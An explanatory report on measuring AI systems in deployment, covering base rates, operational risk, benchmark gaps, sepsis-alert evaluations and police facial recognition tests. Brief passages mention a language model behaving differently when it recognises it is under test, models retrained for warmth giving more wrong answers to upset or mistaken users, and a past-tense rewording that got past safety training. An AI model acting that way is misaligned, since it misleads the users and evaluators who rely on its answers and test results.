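# Metrics for governing AI systems in use, and how to build evaluations around real inputs and operational risk

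## What is measured in deployment, and why a good test score can mislead

Deployment is the period when an AI system is in use, by real users or on real cases. Deployment metrics are the measurements an organisation takes in that period to decide whether to keep, change or withdraw the system. A hospital with software that warns of infections can count the patients it misses, its false alarms and the minutes nurses spend answering them. A company with a chatbot can count wrong answers, complaints or outages.

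A raw count means little on its own. Ten false alarms a day is a heavy load on a ward of 20 patients but a light one across a hospital of 2,000, so every count needs a denominator, such as the number of patients, alarms, messages or miles. The resulting rate needs a comparator, the record that the system has to match or beat, such as that of the previous model or the staff who did the work before. Somebody also has to choose a threshold, a value that triggers an action. This can be the score at which the system raises a flag or the failure rate at which managers must step in.

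### Laboratory tests, real inputs and live use

In a laboratory test, developers run the system on a fixed set of items assembled for the test, with known correct answers. A benchmark is a standardised test of this kind, such as a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Benchmarks are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and they allow direct comparisons between systems.

A pre-release evaluation on real inputs replaces the assembled items with cases from actual use, such as last year's patient records or a sample of past conversations. The evaluators run the new system on these cases and keep its outputs away from patients and customers, so its errors harm nobody. They get roughly the right cases, but they can't learn what people do with the outputs, such as whether nurses have stopped trusting an alarm.

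Monitoring a system in use can reveal problems that testing missed, but by then errors reach people, and the correct answers needed to check the system's outputs may arrive late or never. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the post-deployment period as starting once a system is in at least partial operation, and counts any measurement after that point as monitoring.

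These settings differ largely in their input distribution, meaning the mix of cases a system receives and how often each kind occurs. The designer of a laboratory test chooses the mix, but in live use it depends on real-world conditions and may change. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct outputs. For a fraud detector, the inputs change when customers start paying by phone, a shift that banks often track with a stability index. The relationship changes when fraudsters copy the habits of honest customers, so that a payment pattern that used to be innocent no longer is.

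### One detector, two base rates

Even without drift or any change to the system, a different mix of cases can turn a good result into a poor one. A hypothetical detector flags 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and mistakenly flags 5% of all other cases (its false positive rate). Its developers test it on a set in which half the cases are positive, because a balanced set efficiently provides plenty of examples of both kinds. In real use, the base rate, or the share of cases that are positive, is 1%.

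| Per 10,000 cases | Test set, half positive | Real use, 1% positive |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 5,000 | 100 |
| True cases flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Other cases flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94.7% | 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |

Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. With base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, it equals *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, because 5% of the many negatives is more than 90% of the few positives. The share of flags that are wrong therefore rises from about one in 20 in the test to more than five in six in use.

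Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, rises instead, from 92.5% to 95.0%, because most real cases are negatives and the detector is slightly better at those. A detector that never flagged anything would reach 99%. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would therefore see an improvement just as false alarms began to overwhelm its staff.

Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms but would normally lower sensitivity as well. Even if sensitivity stayed at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct at a 1% base rate. Whether that is worth the effort depends on what a false flag leads to. A precision of 15% may be acceptable if each flag takes a clerk one minute, but intolerable if each one leads to an arrest. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that sensitivity is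 the same in deployment as in the test. It will be lower if the test used textbook cases and the real ones are milder or messier.

### Errors that differ in cost

Precision counts all wrong flags equally, and most error rates count all errors equally. Operational risk is the harm to expect from a system in use. It is the sum, over every kind of failure, of how often that failure occurs times how much harm it does. In a second invented example, two systems each handle 100,000 requests. System A makes 300 minor errors, with a harm of 1 each, and 2 severe errors, with a harm of 500 each. System B makes 600 minor errors and no severe ones. System A's total harm is 1,300 and System B's is 600, although System A makes about half as many errors.

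Risk of A = 300 × 1 + 2 × 500 = 1,300

Risk of B = 600 × 1 + 0 × 500 = 600

System B makes errors about twice as often as System A but carries less than half the risk, so anyone ranking them by error rate would choose the riskier one.

That conclusion depends on the chosen figure of 500. The two systems break even when a severe error counts as 150 times as bad as a minor one; below that, A is better. These weights are partly a matter of judgement, and a hospital, its patients and its insurer may well disagree about them. Writing the figure down at least lets them see how much their figures would have to differ to change the decision.

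### What a clean record proves

The other weak point in the comparison is B's zero. A system may have no severe failures on record because it never fails severely, or because nobody has watched it for long enough. The rule of three puts a number on this. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

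(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

A thousand trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day could see 3,000 failures daily. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

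By this rule, system B's 100,000 requests are consistent with a rate of up to 3 severe errors per 100,000. A rate of only 1.4 per 100,000 would raise B's risk to A's 1,300. A's rate is hardly more certain, because two observed failures are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 per 100,000. B's risk is probably lower than A's, but these data don't establish that.

The rule also has two conditions that tests often break. The trials must be independent, and a thousand prompts made by rewording fifty originals are not. They must also come from the input distribution of real use, since finding no failures on easy cases bounds only the failure rate on easy cases. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently, in which case the bound covers only its behaviour under test.

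### How well benchmarks predict results with real people

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the difference between test results and results in practice the "evaluation gap" and traces it to three causes. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure, because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, or because the questions were already in its training data. Second, benchmarks leave out the people who use the system and the consequences of its use. Third, test designers cannot foresee every way a model can fail. For example, researchers got past the safety training of some models by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

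The clearest evidence on the second cause comes from a randomised experiment. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, and asked them to name the likely conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search.

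When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with odds 1.76 times as high. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

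The transcripts show that some performance was lost before the models answered and the rest afterwards. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, and in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out relevant information. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, but only about a third were correct, and participants were not very good at telling which ones to keep.

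Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. The models' scores on exam questions about the same medical topics were higher than the results with people in 26 of 30 comparisons, and largely uncorrelated with them. They also replaced the human participants with a language model, a common way of making a test more realistic. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are no guide to current systems, and the participants were acting out an illness they did not have. The comparison between the methods is still hard to dismiss, because it kept the models and scenarios the same and changed only who did the typing.

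Bengio and colleagues describe two other studies to support their claim that benchmark scores predict behaviour in use poorly, but both support it less directly than their summary suggests. The first, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), compared five models with versions retrained to sound warmer, using questions about facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which Bengio and colleagues repeat.) The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. But on two popular benchmarks, of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm versions scored about as well as the originals, except for the smallest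 model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. But Ibrahim and colleagues found these errors in a laboratory, using question sets. Their narrower and perhaps more useful finding is that a model's score on a general benchmark can stay flat while its answers get worse for upset or mistaken users, and that a test that includes such users will detect this before release.

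In the second study, *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 6,234 licensed US clinicians, nearly all of them nurses, evaluated more than 307,000 calls with an AI agent that handles patient education, follow-up and administration. This was a safety validation exercise, closer to a very large pre-release evaluation than to monitoring, although Bengio and colleagues speak of real interactions. It is useful because it graded errors by severity. The share of correct advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 96.8%, 98.8% and 99.4% in the next three. Advice with potential for minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.13% and then 0.07%. The figures for severe harm were 0.06%, 0.10% and 0.00%. If, as seems likely, these belong to the last three versions in order, then one update cut total errors by more than half while the most dangerous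 kind became more common. The rule of three applies to the final 0.00% as well. Even if all 307,000 calls had gone to the last version, which they did not, the true rate of severe failures could plausibly be as high as about one in 100,000 calls.

### Six kinds of monitoring, and what practitioners lack

If tests before release leave this much unanswered, the remaining evidence has to come from live use. Rao and colleagues studied how organisations collect it. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, with 33 specialists from US federal agencies, 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and 157 members of a NIST consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the workshop remarks and paper excerpts by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring.

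| Category | What it checks | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of a weekly sample of outputs that expert reviewers mark as wrong |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Minutes of downtime per month |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality | Share of cases that staff and system get right together, against staff alone |
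| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Successful attacks per 1,000 attempts by a test team |
| Compliance | Whether the system keeps to laws, standards and policies | Share of sampled uses that break the acceptable-use policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system's wider effects are good for people | Rate of an adverse event in one group of users, divided by the rate among all users |

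NIST prescribes no metric for any category. The examples in the table are illustrations, though those for operations, human factors, compliance and large-scale impacts follow remarks or questions from the workshops. A system can do well in one category and badly in another. For example, a chatbot can run without downtime while its answers get worse, and the people monitoring its servers will not notice.

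The findings are the views of invited practitioners, so they can indicate what is missing but not how often. The broadest complaint was the lack of trusted standards for what to measure and how to measure it. This is partly because good metrics depend on how a system is used, which makes common tools hard to build. Participants also worried that measures lose their meaning once people are under pressure to improve them (Goodhart's law), and that people search where data are plentiful instead of where the problem is (the streetlight effect).

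The main obstacle to monitoring functionality is a lack of ground truth, the correct answers needed to calculate an error rate. After release, these labels are often late, expensive or unavailable, and without them an organisation can detect that its inputs have changed but not whether its outputs have become worse. User feedback is a poor substitute, and one participant expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. Logs are scattered across many machines and companies, and much of what a deployer would need to know is proprietary. Human factors produced the widest range of unsolved problems, including how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system. Rao and colleagues take this range as a sign that researchers have neglected the area.

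Baselines and thresholds were missing too. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for "deviation thresholds", values at which a departure from the baseline would trigger a review or a correction. One participant remarked that even when monitoring detects an anomaly, it is unclear what the plan is.

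## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: accuracy, missed patients and the burden of alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many milder illnesses. Many hospitals therefore run software that calculates a risk score for every patient several times an hour and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Researchers can check these alerts more easily than most AI outputs, because they can use a patient's later record to determine, at least approximately, whether the patient had sepsis.

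More than half of US hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which released its first sepsis model in 2018. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls the model perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. By 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Most evidence of its accuracy came from Epic's internal documents and from studies the company took part in.

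### The 2021 test at Michigan Medicine

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They compared its scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, from December 2018 to October 2019.

They also changed the definition of sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated each case to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Singh objected to this approach because the model learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, and clinicians miss some cases. His team used clinical criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control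 and Prevention (CDC) and, according to Malcom, removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted.

The main result was an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic reported. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. It is easy to misread as the share of cases detected. NHLBI, the US research institute that supported the study, wrote in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* that the model was 63% effective at detecting sepsis early, but the model detected about half that share of cases.

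The same summary gives 2,552 stays with sepsis, of which the model missed 1,709. The study also counted 6,971 stays with an alert. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 843 / 2,552, or 33%, and precision 843 / 6,971, or 12%. Staff who answered only the first alert for each patient would have to check about eight patients to find one case of sepsis. If they rechecked a patient at every high score to find sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would need 109 checks per case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021).

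### Weighing missed patients against wasted checks

Whether eight checks per case is too many depends on what a check costs and how much good it does. Net benefit puts both on one scale. If *N* is the number of patients, TP the number of correct alerts and FP the number of false ones,

Net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the lowest risk of sepsis at which a patient is worth checking. A doctor who sets *t* at 10% accepts nine wasted checks for every case found, so each wasted check subtracts one-ninth of a case from the net benefit. An alert is worth having only if its net benefit is higher than that of checking everybody and that of checking nobody, which is always zero, since neither policy needs software.

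At Michigan, the alert is better than checking nobody if *t* is below 12.1%, because 843 is then greater than 6,128 × *t*/(1 − *t*). Checking everybody would find the 1,709 missed cases but add 29,775 wasted checks. The alert is better than checking everybody only if *t* is above 5.4%, where 29,775 × *t*/(1 − *t*) is greater than 1,709.

| Net benefit per 1,000 stays | *t* = 5% | *t* = 10% | *t* = 20% |
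|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the alert | 13.5 | 4.2 | −17.9 |
| Check everybody | 17.2 | −37.4 | −167.0 |
| Check nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any alert, the upper limit is its precision, and the lower limit is the share of patients without an alert who have the condition. This alert helps a hospital that will accept between about 7 and 17 wasted checks per case. A hospital that will accept fewer would do better to ignore the alert, and one that will accept more would do better to check everybody.

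This calculation treats a hospital stay as a single decision and every correct alert as equally useful. In practice, the score changes through the day, alerts repeat, and tired staff may stop answering them. Above all, the calculation counts an alert as a success even if it arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, when the doctor learns nothing new from it.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan team had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the chosen threshold, a score of 6, would suit a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases. It said attending physicians and nurses would need a higher threshold to reduce false alarms.

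The reply makes a fair point about false alarms, but it doesn't account for the model's missed cases or low AUC. Michigan Medicine used a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Raising it would have increased the share of sepsis cases missed, which was already 67%. The AUC covers every threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it above 0.63. Retraining the model on local patients might have, but the first version had fixed weights.

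Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, apparently the same 7% that the Michigan team cited as evidence that the model added little. There was one such patient for every 38 alerts. If only these 183 alerts count as successes, *t* must be below 2.6% for following the alert to be better than checking nobody.

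Results varied between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients who had cancer or several illnesses at once. But Michigan was not an outlier. A meta-analysis described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* found a mean AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic responded that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had tested first-generation models.

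### Scores from before and after treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from late predictions. They evaluated the model three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, each time discarding more of the later predictions. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (which can reveal that organs are short of oxygen) as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

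| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, a sign of treatment appeared before the patient formally met the sepsis criteria, so a test that uses only scores from before that point still includes many made after clinicians suspected sepsis. The 2021 study's 0.63 is very close to the 0.62 here, so it probably includes some of these scores too, despite Malcom's description.

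One reason for the drop is that antibiotic orders were among the model's inputs, so a doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise the score by ordering antibiotics. Another is that predicting earlier is harder, because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that more than half of the Epic model's fall from 0.62 to 0.47 came from predicting earlier, and the rest from losing clinicians' clues.

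### The second version at four health systems

Epic started work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The model combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Epic also stopped using billing codes to define sepsis and adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires suspected infection and a marked worsening of organ function.

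The largest independent test is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Wong and another member of the team, Singh, had also worked on the 2021 study. The team followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained the model locally and were using it for live alerts. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

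| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts per case at any later time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

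The new version outperformed the first at every site and every threshold. On the same patients, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7% to 14%. The new version also widens the range in which an alert is worth following, which by the rule above runs from about 2% to 13% at Michigan and from about 3% to 26% in Oregon.

The differences between sites matter as much as the improvement. MetroHealth had the best AUC but not the best precision, because sepsis was rarest there. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than expected or flood its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects infections present on admission more easily than those that develop during a long and complicated stay. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with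 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory, so catching 60% of the rest amounts to catching about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

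Testing a model after it has gone live is also difficult because its alerts can influence the diagnoses used to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of what later labels the patient as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new model, and the sites had already been using alerts from the old one, so the effect was probably small. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing clinicians the results, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

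### How the scoring window changes the result

The last three rows of the table describe the same patients and thresholds, but the number of alerts per case at Michigan falls from 69 to 8 as the time allowed for sepsis to appear grows. A nurse deciding what to do this afternoon needs the figure of 69, while the figure of 8 is more relevant to a team that keeps a list of patients to watch.

Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues systematically studied the effect of such choices in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*. They trained a neural network, unrelated to Epic's model, on US intensive care records, applied it to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin, and scored it in three common ways.

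| Method | What the evaluator scores | AUC in Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Every hourly prediction, which should be high only if sepsis begins within 6 hours | 0.67 |
| Fixed horizon | One prediction per patient, 6 hours before sepsis begins | 0.61 |
| Peak score | The highest prediction before sepsis begins | Similar to continuous |

Scoring at a fixed horizon requires knowing when sepsis will begin, which hospitals don't know in advance. It also leaves open when to score patients who never develop sepsis. Many studies score them at the end of their stay, when they are usually stable and easy to classify. Do and colleagues also tried assigning each of these patients an onset time copied from a patient with sepsis. On the US data, this lowered the fixed-horizon AUC by 0.14. On the Berlin data, it made little difference to the fixed-horizon AUC but raised the peak-score AUC by 0.08,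 because the longer stays of patients without sepsis had given them more chances to reach a high score by luck.

The peak score can also overstate accuracy, as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows for Epic's second version. In 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, the AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score and 0.62 when predictions were judged hour by hour. There were 6 false alerts for every correct one by the first method and 24 by the second. Most patients without sepsis left within hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm. The hospitals had not retrained the model, which may partly explain why their hour-by-hour result is so much lower than those of Wong and colleagues.

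Continuous scoring comes closest to what staff experience, and it shows how many alarms they would face. With the threshold set to catch 80% of sepsis cases in Berlin, each patient without sepsis triggered 0.55 alarms per hour on average. In a unit with 20 such patients, that would be 264 false alarms a day. Muting a patient's alarms for four hours after each one would cut the number to about 67.

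However, when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off an early false alarm, which then silenced the alerts that would have come in time to help. The number of alerts can also jump when the patient population changes. Sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals spiked when COVID-19 arrived, and Singh warned in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number.

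### What a silent trial can show

In a silent trial, the model scores real patients as they arrive, but staff do not see the results. Tuttle and colleagues used data from such a trial. Dutta and colleagues ran a larger one at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024. They used a version of Epic's second model that they had trained on about 250,000 earlier encounters, and it scored patients every 15 minutes in 198,494 encounters.

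Nobody saw the scores, so they could not influence treatment or the labels, and the trial avoided the self-confirming alerts that can distort a live test. It also let the hospitals forecast their workload before staff had to handle any alerts. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model would have flagged 21% of encounters and caught 82% of sepsis cases, typically 3.4 hours ahead, with a precision of 11%.

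Dutta and colleagues also used the trial to compare three official definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition used in Medicare's quality reports and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. Precision was nevertheless highest under Sepsis-3, which identified more than twice as many sepsis cases as the Medicare definition. A hospital's AUC is therefore hard to interpret unless the hospital also names the definition it used.

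Their decision curves, which plot net benefit against *t*, showed a gain only at low values of *t*, where a false alarm is given little weight. The model also seemed less dependent on clinicians than its predecessor. Discarding scores made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics hardly changed the result, but discarding those made after the first lactate test lowered the AUC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75.

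A silent trial hides alerts from staff, so it cannot show how they will respond or whether patients will get antibiotics sooner. It also cannot fully establish which patients had sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody noticed is counted as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient is counted as false.

### Effects on treatment and deaths

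Studies of live alerts show modest gains in speed. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a study in which patients whose doctors received Epic's alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared visits to children's emergency departments before and after the launch of an alert from an unnamed vendor. After the launch, children received their first dose of fluids 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics 10 minutes sooner, though the antibiotic result was borderline. The death rate among children with sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

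A 2026 preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, reports a much larger effect for Epic's alert. In the four months after one health system switched the alert on, 1.21% of inpatients died, against an expected 1.82%. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected, at 43.5% against 47.0%. But the expected figures come from models trained on the previous 14 months, and the study had no comparison hospital without the alert over the same period. The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt, because preventing every death to which sepsis contributes would cut a hospital's total deaths by only about a third, which is the fall reported here. A change in the mix of patients or an error in the expected rate seems likely to explain at least part of the effect.

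Death rates among patients diagnosed with sepsis can also mislead because staff who look harder for sepsis record milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no lives are saved. In *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* (2026), the share of stays with a sepsis code rose from 2.6% to 4.5% after a hospital introduced its system, while the share that a separate algorithm flagged as sepsis stayed at 9.2%. Suppose 52 of 260 coded patients die, a rate of 20%. If staff also code 190 patients with milder cases, 9 of whom die, the rate drops to under 14%, even though the same patients die in both scenarios. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about an earlier study that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model.

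Comparing patients by how quickly staff responded does not isolate the alert's effect on survival either. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, discusses a study of another warning system in which deaths were 18.7% lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians may respond faster to patients whose infection is obvious, or on shifts with enough staff, and both could affect survival regardless of the alert. According to the review, all of its evidence that sepsis alerts reduce deaths comes from studies without random assignment.

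Randomisation deals with most of these problems, and one randomised trial found almost no effect. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises the trial, in which Scott and colleagues switched on visible alerts for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, at different sites in random order. The main measure of early treatment was 39.0% in one condition and 38.9% in the other, and there was no material effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics. The result shows that staff can receive a prediction and go on treating patients much as before. It does not settle whether Epic's alerts work, because the trial tested different ones.

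## Live facial recognition by British police: one error rate, several meanings

Live facial recognition has the same basic design as a sepsis alert, but police are looking for something much rarer. At Michigan Medicine, about one hospital stay in 15 involved sepsis, while in London only about one passing face in 1,500 leads to a correct alert. A false alert also does a different kind of harm, because officers may stop an innocent person in the street.

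### From the camera to the officer

*The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) explains how the system works. Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the police to stop using it, but this part of her account is uncontroversial.

Within the 24 hours before a deployment, police compile a watchlist of people they want to find, such as suspects, people who have missed a court hearing, and sex offenders living under court-imposed conditions. Software turns each person's photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. Cameras on a van or lamppost then film everyone who walks through an area. The software makes a template of each face it detects and gives it a similarity score against every template on the watchlist. If a score is above the threshold, the system alerts an officer, who reviews the match and decides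 whether to stop the person. If no score is high enough, the system deletes the new template at once.

Two rates describe the software's accuracy. The true identification rate, or sensitivity, is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that trigger a correct alert. The false identification rate, which police usually call the false alert rate, is the share of passes by everyone else that trigger an alert.

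### A test among real crowds

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test NeoFace V4, the software they both used, made by the Japanese company NEC. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results.

In July and August 2022, 405 volunteers, mostly extras from acting agencies, walked repeatedly past police cameras at four deployments in central London and one in Cardiff. They mingled with crowds of 7,000 to 38,000 people a day. Police kept them off the real watchlists to avoid disrupting the operations. The laboratory later replayed the video through the software, using photographs of the volunteers and about 178,000 custody photographs of other people as its watchlist. Staff had scanned each volunteer's badge at every pass, so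 the laboratory knew which volunteers had passed the camera and when, information that police don't have for an ordinary crowd.

The custody photographs showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. There were also about 20 times as many of them as on any watchlist the police had used, because a longer list produces more false matches to study. To estimate the rate for a realistic list, Mansfield relied on the fact that the software compares each face with every image. When false matches are rare, their rate is therefore roughly proportional to the length of the list:

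False alert rate with *c* × *N* images ≈ *c* × false alert rate with *N* images

For a watchlist of 10,000 images, he divided the observed rate by 17.8. The table shows the results at the software's standard face-detection settings, with about 4,000 passes for each rate.

| Threshold | True identification rate | False alert rate, 178,000 images | Expected rate, 10,000 images | Volunteers falsely matched (Asian / Black / White) |
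|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Under 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | Under 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.56 to 0.64 eliminated false alerts in the test, but the share of listed volunteers the software missed rose from 6% to 21%. At 0.60, the default, looser face-detection settings raised the true identification rate to 89% and the expected false alert rate to 0.017%, or one in 6,000 faces.

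At a low threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 22 of the 111 Black volunteers, 8 of the 98 Asian volunteers and 3 of the 170 White volunteers, a statistically significant difference. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference at 0.60 or above, and his criteria therefore counted the system as equitable at those settings. However, a system with very few errors passes such a test easily.

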